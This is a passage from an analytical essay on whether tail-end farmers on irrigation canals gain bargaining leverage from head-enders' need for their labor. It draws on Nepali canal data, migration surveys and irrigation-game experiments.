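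The tail-enders therefore need some way to act as a group, which a head-ender can try to prevent by privately offering one of them more water. If head-enders believe the threat to withhold labor, they'll share the water and the tail-enders won't have to strike. So the absence of strikes on a canal doesn't show whether tail-enders have a lot of power or none.

Farmers in Kottapalle, an Indian village that Tang and Ostrom discuss, have the kind of organization they would need to withhold labor together. When water is scarce, its leaders may collect money from members to lobby officials for more. Its employees also help keep upstream communities from blocking the flow. The farmers have leaders, money and a common position toward the people upstream, though they aren't withholding labor in this example.

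In Tanrwan, the village in Bihar whose farmers used to patrol their canal, the farmers had been repairing their channels as a group twice a year when a government agency required them to line 3.1 kilometers of channel with bricks. The farmers wanted to wait until the earth had settled, and the agency mistook the delay for a lack of cooperation. The leader of the farmers' society was later accused of embezzling materials, which nobody could check because neither side had kept records. According to Tang and Ostrom, these unresolved conflicts left the farmers cooperating less than they had before the agency organized them.

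### What each side loses in a standoff

A tail-ender can hold out longer if he has another source of water or income. But if that source is good enough, he has no reason to bargain. Tang and Ostrom compare two groups of farmers on the Lam Pra Plerng irrigation project in Thailand. In Amphoe Choke Chai, farmers got enough water from the natural flooding of rivers, so few joined the irrigators' organization or worked on the canals. They lost almost nothing by refusing to work, but they also had little to gain from the canals. Farmers in Kaset Samakee, near the head of the same project, had no other water, and their soil was porous, so the ditches had to carry water quickly. Most of them followed the water schedule and helped maintain the ditches.

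The earlier example gives the same result. When T could net 20 from a job in town, he came out of the bargain with 35 instead of 25. A better job would help him more, but only up to a point. Once he could net 50 in town, the two farmers could make 100 apart, as much as they could together, so T would do just as well to leave.

The tail-ender has less bargaining power when the head-ender has a good alternative to an agreement. Suppose H could net 70 from a well if the talks failed. The gain from agreement would fall from 50 to 30, and T would net 15 instead of 25. H doesn't have to use the well for it to have this effect, as long as T believes he would use it if they didn't agree.

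Wells have become a common but expensive alternative in China. Wang, Su and Araral (2022), in *Migration and collective action in the commons*, report that the number of wells in China rose from about 138,300 in 1964 to 5.08 million in 2011. They estimate that pumping groundwater individually costs a farmer 150 to 200 yuan per mu (a fifteenth of a hectare), compared with 20 to 30 yuan for collective irrigation. Better-off villagers tend to pay for their own pumps and then have no reason to help maintain the canal. Poorer farmers, who can't afford to pump, lose those neighbors' labor. If the farmers with pumps are at the head of the canal, the tail-enders also lose the people they could have bargained with.

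### Hired workers

Head-enders can also replace their neighbors with hired workers, and how much this hurts the tail-enders depends on the wage. In the landslide example, the canal needs 20 days of work before it can carry water worth 200. If the wage is 5 a day, H can reopen it without T for 87.5, by working five days himself at a cost of 12.5 and hiring workers for the other 15 days at a cost of 75. T can offer to take over five of the hired days, which would cost him 12.5 in labor and save H 25 in wages. If they split the gain of 12.5 evenly, T nets 6.25.

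| Daily wage | H's lowest cost without T | Lowest total cost with T | T's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 150 | 100 | 25 |
| 15 | 187.5 | 100 | 43.75 |
| 20 or more | 200 | 100 | 50 |

Without hired workers, T would net 50. He nets half of that if H can hire workers at a wage of 10, and an eighth of it at a wage of 5. T nets less because H has a cheaper way to get the work done, even though the canal, the landslide and the usefulness of T's work are unchanged. If wages in the district rise, T gains leverage even if he does nothing differently.

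Unlike labor, a cash payment itself leaves no gain for T and H to split. Suppose T takes a job in the city and sends 5 for each day he owes, so that the farmers can hire a substitute. H could have hired the same worker for 5, so T's payment saves H exactly what it costs T. T can still buy water this way, but he can't demand more for his money than it is worth.

That argument fails if H has no cash or there is nobody to hire. The wage in an ordinary month may also be misleading, because hill canals tend to break during the monsoon, when everyone who might do the work is busy with their own rice.

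### When farmers leave

Many young people and men have left farming villages in Nepal and China to work elsewhere. In theory, this could help or hurt the downstream farmers who stay. Each remaining farmer's labor should be worth more because workers are scarce. But migrants also send home money, which can pay for hired workers or private wells, and the remaining farmers may maintain less of the canal.

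Wang, Chen and Araral (2016), in *The Effects of Migration on Collective Action in the Commons*, used a survey of 1,780 households in 18 Chinese provinces and found that migration reduced collective irrigation, after controlling for many other influences. Wang, Su and Araral (2022) used a later survey of 1,985 households in 169 villages and found that farmers helped build and repair irrigation works less often in villages where more people had left.

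Villages where the canals have failed may also lose more people, which would produce the same correlation. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by using each village's distance from the county center, assuming that distance affects how many people leave but has no direct effect on repairs. That is a strong assumption, because remote villages may also depend more on farming or get less government help.

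They attribute about two-thirds of the drop to weaker village leadership and lower dependence on irrigation. The leader of Huangni, a village in Jiangxi Province, said repairs had become hard to organize because the people who had left no longer needed the canals. Weak leadership makes it harder for farmers to refuse work together, and head-enders who depend less on the canal have less reason to fear a refusal. However, the survey measured dependence by whether people were eager to attend meetings about sharing water, which may largely reflect how willing they were to cooperate in the first place.

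China required villagers to contribute labor to water projects until 2003, and since then the work has been voluntary. Migration may do more damage where nobody can require the remaining farmers to work. The survey measured participation in repairs, so it can't show whether the farmers who still took part got more water in return.

Leder, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2024), in *Rural out-migration and water governance*, surveyed 377 households in ten villages in far-western Nepal in early 2021. About 61 percent had had at least one migrant in the previous five years, and 83 percent of the migrants were men. Collective labor on the canals hadn't fallen, because women had taken over the absent men's work. Households with migrants were also more likely to take part in water users' groups or irrigation committees. Tail-end households that still send a worker can still threaten to withhold labor,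 so migration doesn't seem to have taken away their bargaining power in these villages.

Women can replace men in maintenance work only if the other farmers accept their labor. Meinzen-Dick notes that in much of South Asia, ideas about religious pollution may keep women from this work, which makes it hard for households headed by women to meet their obligations and keep their water rights. If only men's days count under a canal's rules, a family whose men have left can't offer labor or threaten to withhold it.

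Many associations have changed such rules. Meinzen-Dick, Pradhan and Zhang (2022), in *Migration and Gender Dynamics of Irrigation Governance in Nepal*, surveyed the leaders of 336 water users' associations by phone in 2019, and nearly 79 percent reported that men had migrated from their systems in the previous five years. The associations had made it easier for women to take part and for members to contribute money instead of labor. Relatively few leaders said a labor shortage was causing their system to deteriorate.

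Those answers may be too optimistic. Almost all the leaders were men, many of the interviewers worked for the government's irrigation department, and leaders may not like to admit that their canals are falling apart. Farmers managed 86 percent of the systems without migration but 56 percent of those with it, so a simple comparison of the two groups would partly reflect differences in who manages the canals. *Migration and marginal voices reshape irrigation management in Nepal* (2026), a Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences news item about research led by Leder, still describes male migration as a strain on farmer-managed irrigation.

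The switch from labor to cash may have weakened the tail-enders' bargaining power, even if the canals are in good repair. When a woman takes her husband's place on a work crew, the household keeps its leverage, but a household that pays a fee can be replaced by anyone with the same amount of money. A survey of the canals' condition wouldn't detect this loss.

The remaining farmers on the gravity canal at Aspres-sur-Buëch, in southern France, stopped supplying water to its tail end. The canal waters 77 plots belonging to ten farmers, who used to send the water down its branches in a ten-day rotation but gradually abandoned this over about 15 years. *A situated agent-based model to reveal irrigators' options behind their actions* (Richard, Bonté et al., 2022) connects the change to a wider decline on canals of this kind. With fewer farmers to maintain them, the channels carry less water or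 serve fewer plots, and the farmers have less reason to coordinate. Some would rather water their best-supplied plots whenever they like and leave out the others, which they consider unprofitable.

During the 2017 season, when the farmers used no rotation, all the downstream plots went without irrigation. Richard and colleagues simulated that season with and without the old rotation. Farmers gave up irrigating three plots with the rotation and 23 without it, all 23 of them downstream. Without the rotation, the upstream plots had enough water for irrigation on an average of 71 days instead of 25. The simulation didn't include maintenance, so it doesn't show whether a lack of workers made the farmers stop taking turns.

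Scarce labor evidently didn't protect the downstream plots. The upstream farmers could get by with a smaller canal, so they didn't have to win back the workers they had lost. Downstream farmers were also less likely to unite because some of them had plots upstream too. One of them, with 20 plots, didn't have time to water them all during his turns and preferred to focus on those upstream. Another had three of his four plots downstream, and in the simulation he lost irrigation on all three when the rotation ended. Richard and colleagues couldn't explain why he hadn't defended the rotation, but suggested that he may have misunderstood how the canal worked or lacked political influence.

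## What the Nepali irrigation data show

To find out whether tail-enders usually get more water where head-enders need their labor, researchers have to look beyond one small canal in France and compare many canals that demand different amounts of work from their farmers. Ostrom and Gardner supported their argument with evidence from a study of irrigation in Nepal, and Ostrom's research group kept adding canals to that study for years afterward.

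In the Nepali data, tail-enders do much better on farmer-managed canals than on agency-managed ones. That alone isn't evidence of leverage, because farmers may run canals better than officials for many reasons. Two other findings bear on leverage more directly: tail-enders tend to do worse where the headworks is permanent and better where the canal needs a lot of maintenance.

### How the researchers built the database

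The study grew out of a 1989 trip to Nepal, where a project funded by USAID, the American aid agency, sent Ostrom and two colleagues to assess a program for decentralizing the government. In a keynote speech, *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital to Outperform Agency Managed*, Ostrom recalled that the program was one of the most centralized of its kind in the world, and that simply criticizing it didn't seem useful. The team decided to study irrigation instead, since Nepali farmers already ran many of their own canals.

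To build the Nepal Irrigation Institutions and Systems database, researchers collected 135 case studies of individual canals, many of them by Prachanda Pradhan and Robert Yoder. They coded each study by recording its details on a standard form, so that they could compare the canals. Many entries had gaps because the people who wrote the case studies hadn't all asked the same questions. The team then visited 80 canals to fill in missing facts, check the earlier coding and add new cases. Ostrom reports that the earlier coding was quite accurate and that the new cases strengthened the patterns the team had already found.

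John Ambler of the Ford Foundation, which supported the visits, worried that farmer-managed canals might do better only because they were smaller. Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of small canals and 20 percent of large ones supply their tail-enders well, whoever manages them. If farmers run 30 small canals and 10 large ones, 20 of their 40 canals will do well. If an agency runs 10 small canals and 30 large ones, only 12 of its 40 will. The farmers would seem to be better managers, although management made no difference. The team therefore added larger farmer-managed canals and smaller agency-managed ones to compare canals of similar size.

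Shivakoti and Ostrom (1993), in *Farmer and Government Organized Irrigation Systems in Nepal*, compared 127 canals across Nepal's three main types of terrain. Wai Fung Lam analyzed 150 in a 1998 book, and by 2000 the database covered 231, of which farmers managed 183 and government agencies managed 48. Because the database grew by adding to the same collection, the later results don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

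The canals aren't a random sample either. Researchers may prefer to write about canals that are unusually well run or easy to reach. Ostrom had also read some of Pradhan and Yoder's work before starting the project, so the data used to test the theory probably include some of the canals that suggested it.

### How much water reaches the tail

In the group's analysis, 53 percent of the farmer-managed canals delivered adequate and predictable water to their tail ends, compared with 11 percent of the agency-managed ones. If those percentages apply to all 231 canals, about 97 of the 183 farmer-managed canals met the standard, but only about 5 of the 48 agency-managed ones did. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

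But if the need for maintenance labor gives tail-enders leverage, we also need to explain why nearly half of the farmer-managed canals failed to meet the standard. Their streams may carry too little water, their headworks may need little repair, or their tail-enders may be unable to act together. If these canals had as much water as the successful ones and needed as much labor, the need for labor wouldn't explain why some tail-enders do well and others don't.

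Adequate water at the tail is also different from a fair division. Suppose that farmers at each end of a canal need 100 units. On one canal, both ends receive 70. On another, the head receives 200 and the tail receives 100. Tail-enders have enough water only on the second canal, though the first divides its water equally. Comparing adequacy alone would favor canals with more water.

Ostrom's group also looked at technical efficiency, its term for the proportion of water at the head of a canal that reaches the tail. This comes closer to measuring how farmers share water, because it doesn't depend directly on the size of the stream, but leaks also affect it. If little water reaches the tail, head-enders may have taken the rest, or it may have soaked into the ground on the way.

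The group's measure of farm output, cropping intensity, can hide unequal sharing. It counts how much of the land farmers plant over a year, so three crops on every field make 300 percent. If farmers at the head grow three crops and those at the tail grow one on an equal area, the canal averages 200 percent, the same as if everyone grew two. Ostrom argues that agency-managed canals have lower cropping intensity because few of their tail-enders get water outside the monsoon. That is plausible, but researchers need separate figures for the head and the tail to check it.

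### Lam's analysis of 150 canals

Lam tried to separate the effect of management from that of the landscape. Ostrom reports that Lam measured each canal's physical condition, how much water was available to farmers in different seasons and the productivity of the land. He then used multiple regression to estimate how much results differed between canals that were alike in the other recorded respects. The farmer-governed canals did significantly better on all three measures. The form of governance explained more of the variation than any other factor, including canal size, terrain and the number of farmers.

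These controls make it much less likely that the farmers' canals did better just because they were small. But they don't show that tail-enders benefited from bargaining power, because the farmers' own rules, monitors and fines might protect even tail-enders whose labor isn't needed.

If labor is the main reason tail-enders do better on farmer-managed canals, most of their advantage should disappear among canals that need equal amounts of maintenance. The factors Ostrom lists from Lam's analysis don't include labor, so the large effect of governance could include some effect of labor or come entirely from better rules and monitoring.

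Ostrom also compares Nepal with 47 farmer-governed canals in the Philippines, which Romana de los Reyes described in 1980. Their performance varied, but few did as badly as government canals. The farmers' success may therefore not be unique to Nepal, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labor either.

### Permanent headworks and lined canals

Most agency-managed canals in the Nepali data have metal gates and cement linings. Ostrom's group found that performance varied with the type of improvement. Canals with permanent headworks generally performed worse than those without, while fully lined canals performed well.

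The bargaining model predicts the harm from permanent headworks. Suppose a stone-and-mud headworks delivers nothing without maintenance, and each day of work adds water worth 10. In the earlier two-farmer example, T received water worth 75 out of 200. Now suppose a permanent headworks delivers water worth 150 without any maintenance, and each day of work adds only 5. The total is still 200, but T now gets water worth less than 19 because H has much less reason to share.

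A lining can help T even if H takes as much water as before. If H leaves 50 units in an earthen canal and 20 leak away, T receives 30. If a lining stops the leaks, T receives all 50. The lining also saves labor, because farmers no longer have to seal the channel with clay, and this should weaken T's bargaining position. The good results on lined canals suggest that tail-enders gain more from the water saved than they lose in leverage.

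The contrast also counts against the idea that government construction harms farmers' cooperation whatever the government builds, because lined canals should then have performed badly too. But some aid programs provided linings and headworks together, which makes their effects harder to separate. Shivakoti's *Alternative Interventions to Assist Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal* describes a World Bank-funded program that usually paid for work on the headworks, a lining for the main canal and a retaining wall. To estimate the separate effects of linings and headworks, researchers need enough canals that received one but not the other.

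Ostrom gives two reasons why permanent headworks might hurt tail-enders. Head-enders no longer need their labor, and because farmers no longer have to meet every spring to plan the rebuilding, they have fewer occasions to discuss how to share the water. The agency that built the headworks had often ignored the farmers' existing water rights and left them to work out a new division among themselves.

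These explanations lead to different predictions. If meetings matter, farmers on a canal that needs little work could still share water well as long as they met every year, but if leverage matters, tail-enders would have little to offer at those meetings. Ostrom also says permanent headworks need not reduce performance if the people who build them respect farmers' existing rights and organizations. If that is right, secure rights can protect tail-enders even after they lose their leverage.

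Officials' behavior could also explain part of the pattern. USAID attributes the weaker performance of government canals to the incentives of both farmers and irrigation officials. An official whose job doesn't depend on whether water reaches the last field has little reason to stop head-enders from taking it. Tail-enders on that canal could get too little water even if head-enders badly needed their labor.

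The most direct evidence for leverage is Ostrom's statement that her group consistently found water was shared more equally between head and tail on canals that required a lot of labor. But the effect could partly run in the opposite direction. Tail-enders who receive water have a reason to turn up for work, so canals where water is shared more equally may record more days of labor. To rule this out, researchers would need to use a canal's length, slope and flood damage to estimate how much work it requires, rather than counting the days farmers worked.

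### Canals with and without farmers' labor

The need for labor varies widely between canals. The Raj Kulo in Argali irrigates 48 hectares, according to SES Library, so its average of 1,692 man-days a year comes to about 35 days per hectare. Shivakoti studied 13 hill canals that had received outside help and found that farmers at Bhorletar, Handetar and lower Hyangja contributed no labor or cash. The government irrigation department had built those canals and still paid for their upkeep.

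Bhorletar shows that a canal can raise farm output without any labor from its farmers. It was among the canals with higher yields and cropping intensity after the outside help, though its farmers also had support from an agricultural program. Average yields don't show how farmers divided the water, so we can't tell whether tail-enders shared in the improvement. On the Thulo Kulo, which needs even more labor per household than the Raj Kulo, Martin and Yoder's measurements showed that fields at the tail received nearly all the water due to them. These cases fit the leverage argument, but they would also fit almost any other argument for farmer management.

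Lahachok may be more informative, because an agency manages it but farmers still clear its silt. Shivakoti explains that farmers do this work because the district irrigation office gave Lahachok a smaller budget. If tail-enders there received more water than those on other agency-managed canals, farmer management couldn't explain the difference. The tail-enders' labor might explain it, provided that head-enders needed that labor to maintain the upper part of the canal.

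Farmers at Rapti-Nawalpur pay for upkeep mostly in cash, at rates that rise from 180 rupees per hectare at the head of the canal to 360 at the tail. Part of the money goes toward the wages of a man who monitors the water during the monsoon. On the Raj Kulo, by contrast, all farmers owe labor for their rice land at the same rate. The higher charge at the tail of Rapti-Nawalpur may cover the cost of bringing water farther, or it may reflect the weaker bargaining position of farmers who can offer only money. Rapti-Nawalpur also had the largest increase in cropping intensity of the canals Shivakoti studied, mainly because water became available all year, so its tail-enders may be better off than before despite the higher charge.

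Labor became much scarcer on the Chaurasi canal after the government built the Hyangja canal. Only half as many farmers now benefited from Chaurasi, but the work at its source stayed the same. Shivakoti reports that the remaining farmers had to supply three times as much labor and almost twice as much cash. Losing half the users would explain only a doubling of the labor, so the canal may also have needed more work for some other reason.

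The extra work should have given Chaurasi's remaining tail-enders a lot of leverage, and comparing their water supply before and after would be a good test of whether it did. But Chaurasi was the only one of the 13 canals with serious trouble finding workers for emergency repairs. The head-enders' need for labor evidently wasn't enough to produce a bargain that reliably supplied it.

On almost all of the canals Shivakoti studied that used labor for yearly maintenance, each household had to contribute the same amount, but in emergencies farmers with more irrigated land had to contribute more. Tang and Ostrom's explanation that equal contributions get people to an emergency quickly would predict the opposite. The pattern fits better with the idea that farmers insist on proportional contributions when the work is heavy.

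### Which canals received permanent works

Nepali canals did not receive permanent headworks at random. Engineers may have built them where the river was too large or violent for a barrier of stones and mud. Those canals might have supplied their tail-end farmers badly even without permanent headworks, and a simple comparison would then wrongly attribute the poor supply to the headworks. Lam's controls for terrain reduce this problem, but two canals in the same kind of terrain can still have very different rivers.

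According to Shivakoti, the irrigation department usually selected its projects through a political process in which groups of farmers might lobby for help. If influential head-enders did most of the lobbying, permanent works may have gone to canals that were already unequal.

Other programs, by contrast, favored farmers who were probably well organized already. The World Bank-funded program, for example, required farmers to request the project together, deposit 5 percent of its estimated cost in a bank and promise labor worth another 20 percent. Farmers who could do that might have shared water well even without new works.

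Staff of a project in the Indrawati river basin, east of Kathmandu, listed 119 canals longer than half a kilometer and chose 19 of them. They looked for a reliable source of water, room to irrigate more land and existing members who would accept newcomers. A reliable stream makes it easier to supply the tail of a canal, and members who welcome newcomers may be more willing to share. But the staff also found that the farmers on the chosen canals weren't organized to run them, which would tend to make sharing worse. It is hard to tell which influence was stronger, so the selection could make sharing look either better or worse than it would in a representative sample.

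Some trait of the farmers themselves, such as trust, may also explain both the hard work and the sharing. Neighbors who trust one another might turn out for every repair and leave water for the people below them without thinking of it as a trade. Controlling for the number of farmers helps a little, since trust is easier in small groups, but members of small groups don't always trust one another. Ostrom describes Nepali farmers as relatively similar, with most owning less than a hectare and wanting water for the same crops. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of a farmer's position on the canal, but the results may apply less well where wealth varies widely.

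### Inequality in the wider research

In a chapter of *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), Pranab Bardhan and Jeff Dayton-Johnson reviewed large surveys of locally managed irrigation to see how differences among users affect their success in managing a shared resource. The only consensus they found in the research was that the relationship is complicated.

That result weakens the leverage argument less than it may seem to, because inequality of wealth and inequality of position can have quite different effects. A survey that measures only how unequal the farmers are would group rich tail-enders who can afford wells with rich head-enders who can afford hired workers. It wouldn't show whether the head-enders needed the tail-enders' labor.

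*The Drama of the Commons* warns against assuming that a pattern from Nepal holds everywhere. The difficulty of bargaining within Nepal is another reason for caution. *Inequality of access in irrigation systems of the Mid-Hills of Nepal* describes negotiating for water as burdensome for tail-enders. A tail-ender who has to spend days in meetings and disputes to get his share may decide that it isn't worth the effort, even if the head-enders need his labor.

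The same paper notes that land with good access to water is worth more, which reinforces existing differences in wealth. But land prices can't easily show whether tail-enders have leverage. In the basic two-farmer example, H nets 50 more than T whether or not they reach an agreement. If land prices reflected what each farmer nets, the price gap between head and tail would be the same either way.

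Later work on Nepal hasn't separated labor from management either. Suhler's college thesis, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Common-Pool Resources* (2010), estimated how different factors affected the chance that farmers on a Nepali canal would cooperate. The canal's location and type of management both mattered. Location could matter because it determines how much repair work a canal needs, but it could also affect the water supply or the farmers' access to markets.

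Repeated surveys of the same canals could help more, because they would show whether water sharing changes when the need for maintenance labor changes. Researchers have returned several times to the 19 canals of the Indrawati project, according to SES Library's *Tallo Jhankri Ko Kulo, Dubachaur Village Panchayat, Sindhupalchok District, Nepal*. But all 19 received both physical improvements and help with organizing, so any change in sharing could have come from either.

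### Results that would count against leverage

The leverage argument and the simpler claim that farmers are better managers lead to the same predictions for most Nepali canals, but to different ones for farmer-managed canals that need little labor and agency-managed canals that need a lot.

| Manager | Labor needed from farmers | Tail-enders' water if labor protects them | Tail-enders' water if farmer management protects them |
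|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | A lot | Good | Good |
| Farmers | Little | Poor | Good |
| Agency | A lot | Good | Poor |
| Agency | Little | Poor | Poor |

It would seriously weaken the leverage argument if tail-enders did equally well on farmer-managed canals whether or not anyone needed their labor. It would also weaken the argument if they did badly on agency-managed canals that depended on their work. Labor and management could both matter, in which case tail-enders would do best on farmer-managed canals that needed heavy maintenance.

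Researchers could distinguish bargaining from trust by looking at where the work is done. If tail-enders get more water only where the intake and upper canal need a lot of repair, that supports the bargaining explanation, because head-enders also depend on those parts. If heavy work on the lower channel is just as strongly associated with equal sharing, a general habit of cooperation is a better explanation. Researchers could also compare districts with different wages, since tail-enders should have less leverage where head-enders can hire other workers cheaply.

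The ideal comparison is between neighboring canals on the same stream, one with a permanent headworks and one without. Nepal has at least one such pair. SES Library describes the Char Hazar canal in Tanahu District, where farmers repair a brush dam every year about 1.5 kilometers downstream from the headworks of a government canal. The two canals probably have similar weather and markets, but the government headworks may take water that Char Hazar would otherwise receive, so they may not start with the same supply. A convincing test would need many such pairs, with water measured at both ends of each canal.

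## What experiments show about labor and fair shares

Surveys of real canals can't easily separate the effect of labor from that of trust. Experimenters can reduce this problem by simulating a canal in a game and randomly assigning who is upstream. Marco Janssen, John Anderies and colleagues have done this with students and villagers. Their games test whether downstream players contribute less when upstream players take too much water, and whether upstream players then take less.

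### The irrigation game

*Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* (Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues, 2012) describes a pencil-and-paper version played by 32 groups of five people in Colombia and Thailand. Twenty-four groups were villagers who made their living from fishing, forestry or irrigation, and the other eight were university students. A typical player earned the equivalent of one or two days' wages.

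The players draw positions A to E, from the head of the canal to the tail, and keep them for ten rounds. In each round, every player receives ten tokens and decides how many to invest in the canal. The group's total investment determines how much water arrives. Ten tokens or fewer bring none, 21 bring 40 units, 26 bring 60, and 46 or more bring the maximum of 100. A then takes any amount of the water, B takes any amount of what is left, and so on down to E. A unit of water is worth as much as a token kept. The players can't talk, and they learn how much the group invested but not who invested it.

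If all five players were selfish and expected the same of the others, nobody would invest. The others would keep their tokens because A would take all the water, and A can't bring in any water alone. The group would earn 50 tokens a round. The most it can earn is 104, for example by investing 46 tokens, keeping four and sharing 100 units of water.

The tail-enders have some leverage in this game, but not enough to insist on equal shares. Suppose A, B and C work together and ignore D and E. They can invest 26 of their 30 tokens, take all 60 units of water and finish with 64. D and E keep their 20 tokens, so the two groups make a total of 84 working separately and could make 104 working together. If they split the gain of 20 equally, as in the Nash bargaining solution, D and E would finish with 15 each and the other three with almost 25 each. Equal shares would give each of the five about 21,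 slightly less than A, B and C could each make without D and E.

In the first ten rounds, the groups earned an average of 72 tokens a round. Players at all five positions invested similar amounts, but A and B took much more water than D and E. On average, E put more into the canal than he got back, so he would have earned more by investing nothing. He did worse than the bargain predicts, perhaps because the players couldn't talk and so had no way to strike one.

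Over the whole experiment, Thai players invested an average of 5.8 tokens a round and Colombian players 4.0. People from irrigation villages didn't invest significantly more than people from other villages. In the first round, players who trusted their neighbors more invested more. Assigning positions at random doesn't remove the influence of trust, but it keeps that influence from being confused with the effect of a player's place on the canal.

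### What happens when players can talk

In the laboratory experiments in *Coordination and Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas*, players could communicate freely. Head-enders tended to limit what they took, tail-enders responded by investing, and the groups reached high levels of investment and earnings. Johannes Jarke-Neuert repeated the experiment in a different laboratory, with more statistical power and a preregistered plan. In his replication study, which has the same title, he reports even stronger main results.

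*Effect of communication in irrigation games* describes a computer model of such experiments and compares ten-round games with limited and full communication. Results were more unequal with limited communication.

Anderies and colleagues ran a later version with 105 students in 21 groups. Before each of 20 rounds, players had 40 seconds to chat by text. They then invested in the canal and spent 50 seconds opening and closing gates on a screen as the water flowed past. In the first ten rounds, the canal deteriorated by 25 points a round, and each token invested restored one point. The groups' investment settled at about 25 tokens a round, just enough to maintain the canal.

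Average group earnings in those rounds ranged from 75 to 79 tokens across the experiment's four treatments. Selfish play would have produced 57.5 tokens and full cooperation 97.8. The best group soon agreed that everyone should invest five tokens and that downstream players should earn something too. But across all groups, D and E invested less than the others and still ended up with less.

The chat rules prohibited threats and promises of side payments. If players took this to include threats to stop investing, the tail-enders couldn't openly use the leverage the game was supposed to give them.

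### Do tail-enders withhold their labor?

In the field experiments, groups invested less after A took a lot of water. During the first ten rounds, they invested an average of 22.6 tokens after A took 20 percent of the water or less, and 17.7 after A took half or more. Investing 18 tokens instead of 22 halves a group's water, from 40 units to 20. Janssen and colleagues interpret the lower investment as retaliation.

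Some of the link between unequal water shares and low investment may have other causes. The group's total includes A's own tokens, and upstream players who had received a high return on their investment tended to invest less in the next round. Players also took a larger share when there was less water, so A was more likely to take a large share in a group that was already investing little. After controlling for the previous round's investment, the researchers found no clear effect of unequal water shares during the first ten rounds.

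In the second ten rounds, when the groups were playing under new rules, higher inequality in one round was associated with lower investment in the next. An increase of 0.1 in the Gini coefficient went with a drop of about one token in the group's investment. The coefficient is 0 when everyone takes the same amount and approaches 1 when one person takes everything.

Players in one of the student groups withheld labor. The player in position D never invested and told the others that 50 cents a round, the value of ten unspent tokens, was enough. The player in position E complained more and more because the others left no water, and in some rounds didn't invest either. By round 14 the canal had stopped delivering water, and the group never invested enough to restart it.

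Another student group's canal collapsed because the players wrongly decided that investing nothing would earn them the most. They had answered only 27 percent of the quiz questions about the game correctly, while groups in the same treatment averaged 55 percent. So a collapse doesn't prove that tail-enders were protesting.

*Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons* (Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas, 2011) compares experiments at Arizona State University with those in the villages. In both settings, head-enders took unequal shares, and downstream players revolted if those shares were very large.

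If the need for labor encourages sharing, head-enders should share more when the canal suffers more damage. Anderies and colleagues varied the damage in the second half of some games. Average group earnings rose from 75 to 80 tokens when damage ranged from 15 to 35 points a round, but fell from 77 to 71 when it ranged from 10 to 80. However, a group's total earnings don't show whether its head-enders shared more.

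### Stationary bandits or fair neighbors

The economist Mancur Olson distinguished between roving and stationary bandits. A roving bandit steals everything because he won't be back. A stationary bandit stays and takes a regular share, like a tax, leaving people enough that they keep producing. He holds back only because he will earn more in the long run.

In the field experiments, a selfish A had little reason to settle for an equal share. A fifth of the water is 8 units when the group invests 22 tokens, while half is 10 units when it invests 18. So A would gain by taking half every time, as long as the others didn't reduce their investment any further. Yet A took 20 percent or less in 106 of the rounds that the researchers compared, and half or more in 76. Some of the players who took less probably cared about fairness, but they may also have overestimated how strongly the others would react.

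Other players acted more like stationary bandits. A's share tended to grow over the rounds, and players in position A took more when they had more trust in their neighbors. Janssen and colleagues suggest that these players trusted the others not to retaliate.

Villagers in position E left an average of 27 percent of the water available to them, although no other player could use it and leaving it cost them real money. Some said that there are always people farther downstream, or that trees and birds may need the last drops. Students in the same position took everything. Selfishness can't easily explain the villagers' choice, though they may have wanted to make a good impression on the researchers.

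Upstream and downstream players can also have different motives. An upstream player may leave water only because he fears that the downstream players will stop investing, while they stop because they are angry at being cheated, even if stopping loses them money. He is then a stationary bandit, who limits what he takes out of self-interest, but his restraint depends on the downstream players' sense of fairness.

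The researchers have described their results in both ways. *Asymmetric Commons Games in the Laboratory and the Field* (Janssen, Anderies and Cárdenas 2009), an earlier paper on the same comparison, emphasized fairness, whereas the 2011 paper referred to bandits in its title. Later attempts to choose between theories were inconclusive. *Comparing agent-based models on experimental data of irrigation games* (Baggio and Janssen 2013) found that a simple mixture of random, selfish and altruistic players matched the behavior of 80 people almost as well as its best model. *Using Agent-Based Models to Compare Behavioral Theories on Experimental Data* (Janssen and Baggio 2017) compared simulations of selfish, altruistic and several other types of players with the behavior of 44 real groups, and no theory clearly did best. The evidence therefore fits a mixture of bandits and fair-minded people at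 least as well as either alone.

### Taking turns at the head

After ten rounds, each group in the field experiments voted on a new rule for the next ten. Twenty-two of the 32 groups chose to rotate the order, so that each player would be first twice. Seven chose a quota of 20 percent of the water per player, and three chose a random order each round.

Rotation gave everyone the same opportunities over the ten rounds, but groups that chose it earned less than before. Players invested more when they were about to go first, then took most of the water, and they invested little when they were near the back of the line. A player who is first for only one round has less reason to keep the others willing to invest.

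When the order was random, players learned their positions only after investing, so they couldn't time their investments in this way. These groups kept up their investment, but we can't conclude much from three groups.

Groups with a quota divided the water more equally, even though the penalty was weak. A die roll gave a one-in-six chance of inspection, and a player caught taking too much had to return the excess and pay six more units. Someone who took 12 extra units would lose 18 if caught, an average loss of only 3, so a selfish player would still cheat. The groups that chose a quota probably had other reasons to respect it as well.

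Janssen and colleagues also report that groups reacted more strongly to greed under the quota. Groups invested an average of 26.9 tokens after A took a fifth or less, and 14.8 after A took half or more. However, they count 108 such rounds, and seven groups playing ten rounds each could have produced only 70, so these figures may be unreliable.

### Bosses and kings

In the irrigation game, A has to worry about the next round. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) removed that concern for the most powerful player by having each group play only once. They divided 280 students into 70 groups of four, and each group played one of six versions.

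In one version, four players start with a common pool of $120. A player keeps only $1 of every $3 he takes out, and the four divide whatever is left equally. Three players move first and can take up to $30 each. The fourth, called the king, sees what remains and can take all of it.

On average, the first three players left about $70 and the king took about $48 of it. Based on these averages, the king earned about $22 and each of the others about $11, or $55 for the group. The group could have earned $120 by leaving the pool alone, and would have earned $40 if everyone had taken $30.

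In another version, the fourth player is a boss, who also moves last but can take at most $30. Groups with a king earned significantly less from the common pool than groups in which everyone moved at once, but groups with a boss did not. The king's right to take everything therefore did more harm than moving last.

The other players can protect themselves from a king only by leaving less for him before he moves, because they have nothing to withhold afterward. Most kings left something in the pool even though emptying it would have earned them the most, so they can't have been purely selfish.

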